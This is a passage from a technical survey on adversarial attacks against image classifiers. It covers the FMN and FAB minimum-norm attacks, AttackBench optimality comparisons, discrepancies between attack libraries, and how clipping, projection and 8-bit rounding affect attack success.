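The second term estimates the remaining distance to the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes. The norm ‖g‖* is the L1 norm if the attack measures δ in L∞, the L2 norm if it uses L2 and the L∞ norm if it uses L1. The steepest step of size α lowers L by about α‖g‖*, so reducing L to zero takes a step of about L/‖g‖*. With L = 0.7 and the gradient (2, 0, −5), the estimate is 0.7/7 = 0.1 under L∞, 0.7/5.39 ≈ 0.13 under L2 and 0.7/5 = 0.14 under L1. The estimate would be exact for a linear model if pixel values had no limits.

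Once the attack has succeeded for the first time, it multiplies ε by 1 − γ after each success and by 1 + γ after each failure. After each success, it also caps ε at the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far. The fraction γ starts at 0.05 or 0.3 and falls to 0.0001, so ε oscillates less than it does with DDN's fixed 5% changes.

After setting ε, FMN takes a gradient step and projects the result onto the ε-ball, using the usual projection for the attack's norm. The step has a chosen L2 length whichever norm the attack uses, and this length also shrinks over time. FMN then clips to the pixel range, so it uses the ball-then-box shortcut instead of the exact joint projection.

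Pintor and colleagues compared the L2 attacks at 1,000 queries, tuning each attack's settings separately for every image. On three defended CIFAR-10 models, the median distances were 0.61, 0.69 and 0.91 for FMN and 0.67, 0.74 and 0.91 for Carlini-Wagner. On an MNIST model trained against L∞ attacks, the median was 1.23 for FMN and 4.22 for Carlini-Wagner. On that model, FMN came within 10% of its final value after 94 queries, and Carlini-Wagner after 799. These runs gave Carlini-Wagner at most 250 steps per value of c instead of 10,000, so they don't show the best it can do.

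FMN's advantage over DDN was smaller. DDN was faster per query and found smaller perturbations on one MNIST model, with a median of 0.79 against FMN's 0.94. Pintor and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images hindered FMN.

FMN also lowered an earlier robustness estimate for a CIFAR-10 model that Rony and colleagues had trained using DDN. The model kept 67.9% accuracy under the full Carlini-Wagner attack at an L2 budget of 0.5. FMN reduced this to 65.5%, though on a subset of the test images.

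### The fast adaptive boundary attack

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces FAB, an attack that projects onto an estimate of the decision boundary instead of a ball around the image. FAB works for the L1, L2 and L∞ norms.

At each iteration, FAB approximates the logits by linear functions around the current image. The boundary between the correct class and each wrong class then becomes a hyperplane, the many-dimensional version of a straight line. FAB estimates the distance to each hyperplane as FMN does, by dividing the logit gap by the appropriate norm of its gradient, and picks the closest hyperplane. It then finds the nearest point on that hyperplane within the pixel box, measured in the attack's norm.

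For example, suppose two pixels have values 0.9 and 0.5, the logit gap is 1.5, and the gradient is (3, 4). Raising the pixels by (a, b) then closes 3a + 4b of the gap. Without the pixel range, the L2 projection is (0.18, 0.24). The first pixel can rise by only 0.1, so clipping gives (0.1, 0.24), which closes 1.26 of the gap and doesn't reach the hyperplane. DeepFool, an earlier attack based on the same linear approximation, projects and then clips in this way. FAB's joint projection raises the second pixel further and gives (0.1, 0.3), which closes the full 1.5.

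Sometimes the hyperplane doesn't pass through the pixel box. If the gap were 3, raising both pixels to 1 would close only 0.3 + 2 = 2.3 of it. In this case, FAB moves to the corner of the box nearest the hyperplane, which is (1, 1) here. Each pixel moves to whichever end of its range narrows the gap, unless its gradient is zero, in which case it stays where it is. The next iteration computes a new approximation from this new point.

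FAB projects both the current image and the original onto the same hyperplane and mixes the two results, because repeatedly projecting only the current image would reach the boundary but could end up far from the original. It also overshoots slightly to get across the real boundary. In the CIFAR-10 and MNIST experiments, the original's projection had a weight of at most 10% and the overshoot was 5%. Whenever the model misclassifies the image, FAB records the perturbation if it is the smallest so far and moves 10% of the way back to the original. At the end, a short search along the line between the original and the best adversarial example shrinks the perturbation further.

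Croce and Hein gave the Carlini-Wagner attack 40 search steps for c, with up to 10,000 iterations each. FAB and Carlini-Wagner succeeded with similar mean L2 distances on five of six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, where FAB's mean was at most 5% lower. On the sixth, an MNIST model trained against L∞ attacks, the means were 1.12 for FAB and 1.76 for Carlini-Wagner. At an L2 budget of 2, that model kept 64.4% accuracy under Carlini-Wagner but only 1.8% under FAB with ten restarts.

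Each FAB iteration takes two forward passes and one backward pass, and a run had 100 iterations, so ten restarts need about 1,000 backward passes. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, this took 1,209 seconds, while Carlini-Wagner took 3,691. Computation time rises with the number of classes because FAB needs a gradient for each one. For datasets such as ImageNet, Croce and Hein propose a version that considers one likely wrong class at a time.

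Multiplying all the logits by a constant can reduce the cross-entropy gradient to zero in floating-point arithmetic, but it doesn't change FAB's hyperplanes. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 90.2% accuracy under PGD. When Croce and Hein divided its logits by a million, PGD with a larger step size reduced accuracy to 2.5%. FAB reduced it to 0.3% without rescaling. Croce and Hein conclude that FAB resists gradient masking, but later tests show that this depends on the kind of masking.

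### How the attacks compare on equal terms

The original papers used different models and computing budgets, but AttackBench gives every attack the same 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It keeps the best perturbation found rather than the last one, which *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) calls an improvement over many existing libraries. Keeping the best one matters for attacks with a moving radius, because their last perturbation may well fail to fool the model.

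To score the attacks, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest perturbation that any of them found for each image, and plot the resulting robust accuracy against ε. An attack's optimality is

(A₀ − A) / (A₀ − A*),

where A is the area under the attack's own curve, A* is the area under the best combined curve, and A₀ is the area if accuracy never fell. If these are 0.36, 0.30 and 0.90, the optimality is 0.54/0.60 = 90%. A score of 100% means that the attack matched the best known result on every image, but a smaller perturbation might still exist. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), which builds on AttackBench, makes the same point that optimality is relative to the pool of attacks, and expects no single attack to come equally close to the best curve on all images and models.

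The table gives L2 optimality on the five CIFAR-10 models. It uses one implementation of each attack.

| Model | DDN | Auto-PGD | FMN | Carlini-Wagner | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.0% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 96.0% | 96.9% |
| Certified defence | 88.7% | 81.1% | 85.2% | 58.2% | 86.1% |
| Trained to resist unseen attacks | 97.9% | 96.6% | 93.7% | 81.3% | 97.4% |
| Trained with extra augmented data | 96.6% | 96.0% | 96.4% | 94.4% | 95.6% |
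| Gradient-hiding defence | 83.2% | 92.8% | 81.2% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| Average | 92.9% | 92.9% | 90.8% | 81.8% | 75.4% |

FAB's low average comes entirely from the gradient-hiding defence. On the other four models it averages 94.0%, slightly more than FMN. It fooled the gradient-hiding model on 98.2% of images, but with far larger perturbations than necessary. That defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so a small change in the image can abruptly change which ones remain. A linear approximation of the boundary is probably of little use against this defence, although FAB works well when logits are rescaled.

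Auto-PGD ties for first place even though it is a fixed-budget attack. Cinà and colleagues ran it up to ten times per image, changing ε between runs instead of between steps. They doubled ε after a failure and halved it after a success until they had one of each, then bisected between the two values.

Auto-PGD also led under L∞ on CIFAR-10, with 97.5%, or 97.6% when aimed at several wrong classes in turn. For L1, PDPGD, another minimum-norm attack, led with 93.2%, followed by L1-APGD with 90.9%. For L0, σ-zero led with 98.4%, and FMN came second with 85.3%. On ImageNet, DDN again led for L2 and σ-zero for L0, while versions of Auto-PGD led for L1 and L∞. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size.

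### Different code for the same attack

The choice of software can matter more than the choice of attack. On the model trained to resist unseen attacks, the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack scored 95.2% in CleverHans and 44.8% in Torchattacks. On the model trained with augmented data, FMN under L2 scored 96.4% with its original code and 48.0% in Foolbox, another attack library. In all four cases the attack fooled the model on every image, so a success rate with no limit on perturbation size would not show these differences.

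Cinà and colleagues traced some of the gaps to particular settings. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox runs Auto-PGD from five random starts by default, while the original code uses one. The extra starts used up the passes before the search could reach smaller values of ε, and L1 optimality on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.9% to about 26%. The same toolbox computes the gradients of two logits separately in its Carlini-Wagner attack, so each step takes two backward passes instead of one. On ImageNet under L∞, the original Auto-PGD code with cross-entropy scored 39.1%, while a version in Adversarial Library that uses a loss based on logit differences scored 97%.

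Some implementations barely ran. Torchattacks' Auto-PGD made one forward pass per image and computed no gradients on batches of images, though under L∞ it matched the original implementation when given one image at a time. AttackBench still lists an optimality of 66.2% for the batched L2 version on the undefended model, where the formula should give zero, so its scores for attacks with very low success rates are unreliable.

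## How does clipping change an attack's success?

The effect of clipping depends mainly on when the attack does it. An attack can search without a limit and clip the perturbation once at the end. It can clip after every step, as PGD does. Or it can update an unclipped copy of the perturbation and clip only the version it tests on the model. Clipping once at the end can stop almost all the adversarial examples the attack found from fooling the model. Switching PGD from clipping after every step to updating an unclipped copy usually changes robust accuracy by less than one percentage point.

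### Clipping a finished perturbation

*Clipping free attacks against artificial neural networks* (2018) notes that evaluators have to clip a Carlini-Wagner perturbation if it exceeds the limit they want to apply. To illustrate how clipping weakens the attack, the paper uses a photograph of a guitar, with "potpie" as the target class and the perturbation clipped to 4 grey levels.

In their October 2026 preprint on L1 attacks, Shirian and colleagues measured the loss on thousands of images. An L1 budget limits the total change but not how the attack distributes it, so a few colour values can change a lot. The researchers kept the L1 budget B and added a cap c on each coordinate. The allowed set contains every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖₁ ≤ B that changes no coordinate by more than c and leaves a valid image.

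The comparison used 4,750 CIFAR-10 images that an undefended ResNet-18 network classified correctly, with an L1 budget of 4 and a cap of 16/255, or about 0.063. Each attack ran twice. The first run had no cap, and the finished perturbation was clipped afterwards. The second run included the cap in the exact projection after every step. The table gives the attack success rates for L1-APGD and the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN).

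| Attack | No cap | Cap applied by clipping at the end | Cap enforced during the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1-APGD | 95.6% | 46.7% | 92.2% |
| FMN | 96.0% | 3.8% | 91.9% |

The last two columns use the same allowed set, so adversarial examples within the cap existed for at least 92% of the images. Clipping at the end missed most of them because it removes whatever exceeds the cap without replacing it. Without a cap, the largest change L1-APGD makes on this network is typically about 0.3, and clipping removes four fifths of it. A search within the cap can use that part of the budget to change other coordinates.

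### Why the minimum-norm attack loses more

Shirian and colleagues don't explain why clipping reduced FMN's success so much more than L1-APGD's, but it may be because the two attacks stop at different points. Like Carlini-Wagner, FMN ends just past the decision boundary, so removing almost any part of its perturbation moves the image back across it. L1-APGD keeps raising the loss after the model has made an error, so many of its perturbations could be much smaller and still cause one.

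Suppose the correct class leads by 2 logits, and raising three pixels by a, b and c reduces that lead by 5a + 4b + 3c. Each pixel can rise by at most 0.4 before it reaches white. The L1 budget is 1.2 and the cap is 0.25.

| Uncapped search | Perturbation found | Reduction in the lead | After clipping to 0.25 | Reduction in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest perturbation | (0.4, 0, 0) | 2.0 | (0.25, 0, 0) | 1.25 |
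| Highest loss within the budget | (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) | 4.8 | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 3.0 |

After clipping, the smallest perturbation fails, while the other still succeeds by a comfortable margin. But a minimum-norm search that includes the cap as a constraint would find (0.25, 0.1875, 0), which removes the whole lead. Its total size is 0.4375, slightly more than the 0.4 needed without a cap.

Scaling the perturbation up before the clip, as Rauber and Bethge do for random noise, wouldn't help here, because the second and third pixels have a change of zero, which stays zero at any scale. Finding out that the second pixel is useful requires computing a new gradient step.

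### How much do L1 attacks rely on large changes?

Shirian and colleagues studied how much of its success an L1 attack keeps when it can't make large changes to single coordinates. They tested six undefended models: a ResNet-18 and a larger WideResNet-28-10 on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on ImageNet. They used all 10,000 test images from each CIFAR dataset and one image from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

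The experiment used L1-APGD, SLIDE and FMN on every model, with 100 steps and one start per attack. The L1 budgets were 2 and 4 on CIFAR and 10 and 20 on ImageNet. These are small compared with the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 12, but undefended models are easy to fool. The caps on the change to each coordinate were 64, 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2 grey levels out of 255, and one run had no cap. Tight caps force an attack to spread its changes over more coordinates. With a budget of 4 and a cap of 2/255, an attack has to change at least 510 coordinates to use its whole budget.

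For each model and attack, they selected the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped success rate. They measured how widely a perturbation spreads by its effective support, ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂². This equals k when k coordinates change by the same amount, and is lower when a few of them dominate. For δ = (0.03, 0, −0.04), it is 0.0049/0.0025 = 1.96, close to the maximum of 2 for two changed coordinates. The table shows some of the results at the larger budgets.

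| Model | Attack | Success, no cap | Selected cap | Success with cap | Fall in largest change | Rise in effective support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | L1-APGD | 96.0% | 16/255 | 92.7% | 80% | 146% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | SLIDE | 90.8% | 32/255 | 88.6% | 56% | 46% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | FMN | 96.0% | 16/255 | 92.3% | 73% | 187% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | L1-APGD | 97.4% | 2/255 | 98.3% | 97% | 1,032% |
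| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | L1-APGD | 89.0% | 4/255 | 85.0% | 97% | 743% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | FMN | 76.0% | 16/255 | 74.0% | 78% | 166% |

All 18 combinations of model and attack met the 95% condition at a cap of 32/255 or tighter. At the selected caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their uncapped success. The largest change fell by a median of 80%, and effective support rose by a median of 177%.

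The 97% figure partly reflects the selection rule, which excludes anything below 95%. The tightness of the caps is more informative. The median cap was 8/255, and it stayed the same when the rule required only 90% of the original success, but rose to 32/255 when it required 99%. Large changes to single coordinates therefore account for only the last few percent of an attack's success on these models.

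A capped perturbation could also look more spread out because it uses less of the L1 budget. To rule this out, Shirian and colleagues reran the attack without the cap on each image where the capped attack had succeeded, setting the budget to the capped perturbation's L1 size. For L1-APGD on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the median largest change was 0.063 with the cap and 0.306 without it, and the median effective support was 90 coordinates with the cap and 37 without it. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, the largest change was 0.016 with the cap and 0.457 without it, and the effective support was about 1,770 and 215 coordinates, respectively. The cap therefore spread the perturbation over more coordinates even when the L1 budget was matched.

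On that ResNet-50, the selected caps also reduced the median LPIPS distance between the original and altered images by 68% for L1-APGD, 38% for FMN and 26% for SLIDE, but nobody checked whether people could see the difference.

The capped runs used the exact joint projection, while the uncapped runs used each attack's original projection, which is less accurate for SLIDE and FMN. The better projection may have offset some of the success these two attacks lost to the cap. A stronger search doesn't seem to change the results much. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, five restarts of L1-APGD raised success from 95.6% to 98.1% without the cap and from 91.8% to 93.9% with it, so the attack kept about 96% of its uncapped success either way. Running FMN for 500 steps instead of 100 gave a similar result.

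### Caps on adversarially trained models

The pattern was weaker and less consistent on four adversarially trained models, where Shirian and colleagues used only L1-APGD and SLIDE. The median selected cap rose from 8/255 to 64/255. Under a rule requiring 99% of the original success, the median selection was no cap.

| Model | Trained against | L1-APGD cap | SLIDE cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | L1 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
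| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | L1, L2 and L∞ | 64/255 | 64/255 |
| CIFAR-10, XCiT-S12 | L∞ | none | 64/255 |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S12 | L∞ | none | 4/255 |

On the two models trained against L∞ attacks, every cap reduced L1-APGD's success by more than 5%. This makes sense because these models have learned to resist small changes spread over many coordinates, so an L1 attack needs the large changes that the cap prevents.

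SLIDE's tight cap on the ImageNet model is only weak evidence against this, because SLIDE was a poor attack there. It succeeded on only 6.0% of images with or without the cap, while L1-APGD without a cap succeeded on 20.8%. A stronger attack might need a looser cap. Success rates were also low on the first two models in the table, between about 8% and 13% without a cap, so these results rest on relatively few adversarial examples.

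### When a tighter cap raises the success rate

On the ImageNet vision transformer, L1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every perturbation that satisfies the cap also satisfies the original limits, so the capped set can't contain more adversarial examples than the uncapped one. A perfect attack would therefore do at least as well without the cap.

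The extra successes are therefore adversarial examples that the uncapped search could have found but didn't. The model classified 800 of the 1,000 original images correctly, so the search missed at least 122. Results from other attacks without a cap confirm this, with FMN reaching 76.0% and SLIDE 71.1% on the same model and budget. An evaluator who ran only uncapped L1-APGD would have reported that 36.5% of the correctly classified images withstood the attack, when at most 21.3% were safe.

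The failed search also distorts the retention figures. At a cap of 4/255, L1-APGD succeeded on 67.3% of the transformer's images. That is 106% of its uncapped success rate but only 85% of the best rate it reached with any cap, so 4/255 would have failed the 95% test if retention were measured against the best rate. The overall claim that 32/255 is always enough still holds, because that cap gave the best rate on this model.

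Shirian and colleagues tested whether more searching closes such gaps, using 700 images and the ImageNet ResNet-50. One run of L1-APGD succeeded on 88.7% of images without a cap and 92.7% with a cap of 64/255. When they ran the attack five times and kept the highest-loss result for each image, success rose to 92.4% without the cap and 94.4% with it. This halved the gap, but only the capped attack succeeded on 18 images, while only the uncapped attack succeeded on four others. FMN, run for 500 steps, also did better with the cap, by 4.7 percentage points.

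A plausible reason is that the cap keeps the search from using most of its budget on a few coordinates early on. Whatever the cause, evaluators can add a few capped runs to an L1 evaluation with little extra compute, and any adversarial example found under a tighter cap is also valid under the original limits.

### Clipping after every step

Clipping reduces an attack's success far less during the search than at the end, because the attack computes its next gradient at the clipped image and can adjust for what the clip removed. An exact projection at each step is therefore less important. After every update, *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026), by Shirian and Vadaei, clips to the caps, clips to the pixel range, and then projects onto the L1 ball. This box-first shortcut gives a valid point, but not always the nearest one.

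*Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) compared the two approaches for Frank-Wolfe attacks. At each step, these attacks approximate the loss by a linear function, find the point in a chosen set where that function is highest, and move part of the way towards it. If the set is the whole norm ball, the attack has to clip the image to the pixel range after each step. If the set is only the part of the ball within the pixel range, the image never leaves that range. Using the restricted set gave a consistent but small improvement. As with the L1 projections that Croce and Hein compared, how much it helps to enforce both bounds exactly depends on the attack.

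### A hidden copy that never gets clipped

Clipping also discards information about the gradient. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked why L∞ attacks need the sign function, given that the raw gradient also indicates how much each pixel matters. Simply removing the sign function from PGD makes the attack worse. Raw gradients differ widely in size between pixels, so a step long enough to move the less sensitive pixels carries the most sensitive ones far past the bound. Clipping then sets all of those to the same value, which erases the differences between them.

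Their remedy, raw gradient descent (RGD), keeps a hidden perturbation that the attack never clips:

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + α · gₜ,

where gₜ is the gradient at the image x + clip(hₜ). The model only ever receives the clipped version, and the attack returns the clipped version at the end.

For example, suppose ε is 8 grey levels and both methods apply gradient steps of +10, +6, −3, −3 and −3 to one pixel. The table compares the pixel's change under each method.

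| Step | +10 | +6 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped after every step | 8 | 8 | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| Hidden copy | 10 | 16 | 13 | 10 | 7 |
| Change the model receives from the hidden copy | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 |

With clipping, one weak step in the opposite direction pulls the pixel off the bound, even though two much stronger steps had pushed it there. The hidden copy retains the full size of the stronger steps, so the pixel stays at 8 until opposing steps cancel the excess. The drawback is that the pixel also returns late when it should come back, much as it does with momentum.

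RGD takes the gradient at the clipped image and adds it directly to the hidden copy, without differentiating through the clip. A pixel beyond the bound therefore still receives updates and can return, whereas such pixels could get stuck when Carlini and Wagner put the clip inside the loss.

Yang and colleagues compared the methods on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with ε = 8/255. They tuned each method's step size separately. They gave PGD a random start and started the others at zero, because those starts worked best.

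| | PGD with sign | Raw gradient, clipped | Raw gradient, hidden copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy after 1 step | 65.51% | 58.74% | 55.65% |
| After 3 steps | 46.74% | 46.70% | 45.14% |
| After 7 steps | 43.19% | 44.54% | 42.88% |
| Pixels at the bound after 7 steps | 86.9% | 59.1% | 70.6% |

PGD put the most pixels at the bound, but RGD fooled the network slightly more often. Reaching the bound therefore isn't enough for a strong attack, because the pixels also have to change in the right direction. Clipped raw gradients did worst, and many pixels barely changed.

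The two raw-gradient methods differ by 3 points after a single step, even though both start from zero and so use the same formula for that step. The hidden copy makes no difference until the second step, so the gap can only come from the separately tuned step sizes. Part of RGD's advantage may be that it can take a longer step, since overshooting the bound does not hurt it.

Yang and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain PGD's success. For a network with one hidden layer, it gives an upper limit on how much the loss can rise in one step, and that limit grows with the size of the change in the perturbation. They conclude that larger changes give larger gains. But a higher limit only allows a larger gain and doesn't guarantee one, so the evidence for their conclusion has to come from the experiments.

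### How much does the hidden copy gain?

In a wider comparison, Yang and colleagues ran seven-step attacks on models from RobustBench in 19 settings across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. RGD lowered robust accuracy more than PGD did in 17 settings and tied in the other two. The median gain was about a third of a percentage point, and only one gain exceeded a point, at 1.15.

The hidden copy helped more when compared with clipped raw gradients. It improved on them in all 19 settings, by a median of 0.7 points and by at most 5.7 points, on a CIFAR-10 model with ε = 16/255. Keeping the unclipped values therefore matters for an attack that uses raw gradients. Clipping harms PGD less because PGD's sign function has already discarded the gradients' sizes.

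The hidden copy also helps less in longer attacks, and with enough steps it adds little. At ε = 16/255, RGD's advantage over PGD narrowed as the number of steps rose from 5 to 20. When Yang and colleagues replaced the first two of Auto-PGD's 100 steps with RGD steps, robust accuracy fell on 10 of 11 models, but never by more than 0.33 points.

RGD's gains over PGD were larger when perturbations were built on one model and tested on another. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, ten-step perturbations built on an undefended ResNet-50 fooled an undefended DenseNet 79.7% of the time with RGD and 65.7% with PGD. PGD did slightly better on the ResNet-50 itself. Against adversarially trained target models, the difference was only 1 to 1.5 points.

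Adversarial training with RGD reportedly made models 1.7 to 16.8 points more robust than training with PGD. The test was a ten-step PGD attack, which is too weak to establish gains of that size.

*Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) makes raw gradients work without a hidden copy by multiplying them by a scale factor, and it still clips after every step. In targeted attacks on a group of adversarially trained models, one version succeeded 98.5% of the time and the sign method 87.8%. Against one model left out of the group, the rates were 22.1% and 3.6%. The paper also reports that adding momentum pushes more of the perturbation past the bound, where the clip cuts it off.

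### Putting the bound into the loss

In *Constrained Gradient Descent*, Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022) object to projection more generally because PGD's loss measures only misclassification and does not account for the clip that follows each step. The gradient may keep pointing out of the ball even when a successful perturbation lies inside it in another direction. Each projection then undoes part of the step and may move the image away from the target class.

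Their attack, constrained gradient descent (CGD), lets the perturbation leave the ball and penalises it for doing so. It minimises

w · L₁ + (1 − w) · L₂,

where L₁ measures how far the model is from the target class and L₂ is the sum of the squared amounts by which pixel values exceed their limits. For example, if a pixel may range from 92 to 108 and the search has reached 111, it exceeds its limit by 3 and adds 9 to L₂. The slope there is 6, compared with 2 at 109, so the pull back towards the limit grows with the distance.

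Lin and colleagues also use a new misclassification term. The margin loss lowers only the highest rival logit, and they noticed that two rival classes could alternate as the highest while the target class never overtook both. Their loss adds up the gaps to every class above the target, so the attack lowers all of those classes' logits at once. With logits of 2, 1.8 and 1 and the third class as the target, the margin loss is 1 and theirs is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8.

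The search works as follows:

1. Start from a random perturbation and take one sign step of size ε, clipped as usual.
2. From then on, use Adam on the raw gradient without clipping, with w = 0.1 at first.
3. Whenever a pixel exceeds its limit by more than a threshold, halve w so that the penalty counts for more. The threshold itself halves every 15 steps.
4. After every step, make a copy of the image, round it to whole grey levels and clip it to the limits. If the model assigns this copy to the target class, stop.

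CGD still uses clipping, since it searches with an unclipped image but tests a clipped copy. This is similar to RGD, except that RGD computes its gradient at the clipped image. CGD computes it at the unclipped one, and only the penalty keeps the two images close.

### Does CGD beat Auto-PGD?

Lin and colleagues ran 100-step targeted L∞ attacks on seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models and two ImageNet models. They report that CGD found 0.9 to 4.2% more adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, and 8.6 to 13.6% more on ImageNet, than Auto-PGD with older losses. These differences combine the effects of using the new loss and removing projection.

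When Auto-PGD used the new loss too, CGD found only 0.3 to 1.3% more adversarial examples. The difference was statistically significant in 11 of 16 tests.

All these percentages are relative to the number of examples the other attack found. On ImageNet with ε = 8/255, CGD's 13.6% advantage over the best older version of Auto-PGD amounts to about 43 extra successes in 50,000 attempts. When both attacks use the new loss, the difference shrinks to about four. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 16/255, CGD succeeded 16 to 63 more times per 10,000 attempts than Auto-PGD with the same loss, a gain of 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points.

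Even this small gain may not come from dropping the projection. CGD also uses Adam and raw gradients, and Lin and colleagues tuned its starting threshold for each model, from 1.5ε to 8ε, while Auto-PGD ran with its standard settings. The results suggest that projection seldom decides whether a well-designed L∞ attack succeeds, although it can in principle work against misclassification. This agrees with the earlier finding that rejecting steps made harmful by projection hardly changed PGD's success.

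CGD took 11 to 19% less time than Auto-PGD for the same number of steps, and it found different adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 16/255, it succeeded on 40 to 79 images per 10,000 where all four versions of Auto-PGD failed, while Auto-PGD succeeded on others that CGD missed. Running both attacks and counting an image as broken if either succeeds gives a lower robust accuracy than using either one alone.

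## What do projection and clipping do to the resulting images?

Each norm bound produces a recognisable pattern in the final perturbation. Under L∞, many colour values change by exactly the full budget. Under L2, most values change by different amounts, and under L1 and L0, a few values change a lot. Saving the image then rounds every value to a whole grey level, which can erase a very small perturbation.

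### The pattern each norm leaves

A linear model shows where these patterns come from. Suppose the gradient of the loss is (2, 1, −5) everywhere, the budget is 0.1 in each norm, and pixel limits don't apply. The table gives the perturbation that raises the loss most.

| Norm | Best perturbation | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | every coordinate changes by the full budget |
| L2 | (0.037, 0.018, −0.091) | changes are proportional to the gradient |
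| L1 | (0, 0, −0.1) | only the coordinate with the largest gradient changes |

A linear function reaches its maximum over a flat-sided shape at a corner. The L∞ ball is a cube, and at its corners every coordinate has changed by ε. The L1 ball has two corners per coordinate, and each changes only that coordinate, as *A derivative-free method for structured optimization problems* (2020) describes in setting up a black-box attack. The L2 ball is round, so the maximum lies in the direction of the gradient.

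On real images, the pixel box makes an L1 attack spread its budget over more coordinates. Under L0, each changed pixel can go all the way to black or white. With random target classes, Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack changed an average of 410 pixels on ImageNet (about 0.5% of the image) and 13 on CIFAR-10 (about 1.3%).

### How many values end at the bound?

The corner argument is exact only for a linear approximation of the loss, because a neural network's loss is curved. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, tested whether the argument still describes the perturbations PGD finds. They ran PGD to convergence on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with ε = 8 grey levels. Most of the changes were +8 or −8, and results on ImageNet were similar.

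They then built a black-box attack that tries only the corners of the cube. It raises some parts of the image by ε, lowers the rest by ε, and switches a part from one group to the other whenever that increases the loss. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, a search of this kind reached a slightly higher loss than PGD, even though it never tried points inside the cube.

Several later papers rely on the same observation. *Square Attack* (2019) reports that successful L∞ perturbations usually have every coordinate at ±ε, except where the pixel range cuts it short. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) searches only the corners of the cube of allowed perturbations. It argues that a misclassified region passing through such a small cube is unlikely to miss every corner, though it used this search on decision trees. *How many perturbations break this model?*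 (2022) also considers only corners, on the grounds that strong attacks such as PGD nearly always use their whole budget.

The most precise count is lower than these descriptions suggest. *GreedyPixel* (2025) examined 1,000 adversarial examples from AutoAttack, the set of attacks that Croce and Hein built around Auto-PGD, with ε = 4/255, and found that 70.43% of the changes were exactly ±ε. The other changes may be smaller partly because Auto-PGD's momentum averages positions, and partly because pixel values are clipped to the valid range.

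The share also depends on the attack's settings. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) found that with some standard step sizes, PGD never reached the bound, so its real budget was well below the stated ε. One remedy in the paper is a step size of ε/√T for T steps. Under L2, that is just enough to reach the bound even if every step is at right angles to all the earlier ones. For 100 steps, the step size is ε/10, whereas ε/100 would be enough if every step went in the same direction.

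### Very dark and very bright pixels

A pixel at grey level 3 can fall by only 3 levels even when ε is 8, so counting only changes of exactly ±ε misses some coordinates that have changed as much as they can.

An L∞ attack can't darken a black pixel, even when doing so would raise the loss, and it can't transfer that pixel's unused budget to another pixel. Suppose an attack raises half the values in a black area by 8 levels and lowers the other half by 8. Clipping cancels all the downward changes, which reduces the L2 length of the perturbation in that area by about 29% and makes the area 4 levels brighter on average. In a white area, clipping cancels the upward changes instead, so the same pattern makes the area darker.

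### Rounding to 256 levels

Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Most attacks work with real numbers, so saving the result rounds each value to the nearest whole number, changing it by up to 0.5 on this scale.

Rounding does not alter a change of exactly 8/255 to an 8-bit image, because the change is 8 whole levels. PGD also stays on whole levels if it starts at the original image and its step size and budget are whole numbers of levels. A random start usually puts the values between levels, although any value that later reaches the bound returns to a whole level. A budget of 0.3, common on MNIST, is 76.5 levels. When Bu, Duan and colleagues changed this budget to 76/255 in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019), rounding no longer undid any of the one-step sign attack's successes.

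Rounding to 8-bit values can disrupt minimum-norm attacks more, because they minimise the size of the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner report only the L2 length of their perturbations. Dividing that length by the square root of the number of colour values and multiplying by 255 gives the root-mean-square change in grey levels. Any value that changes in an 8-bit image must change by at least one level, so the L2 length also limits how many values can differ from the original.

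| Carlini-Wagner L2 attack | Mean length | Colour values | Root-mean-square change | Most values an 8-bit image at that distance can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random target | 0.33 | 3,072 | 1.5 levels | all |
| ImageNet, random target | 0.96 | 268,203 | 0.47 levels | 22% |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 0.32 | 268,203 | 0.16 levels | 2.5% |

Rounding inevitably changes an ImageNet perturbation of these sizes if it is spread over the whole image. In *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) calculated how rounding affects a perturbation that points in a random direction. On ImageNet-sized images, rounding shortens the perturbation if its mean squared change is below about 0.08 and lengthens it above that.

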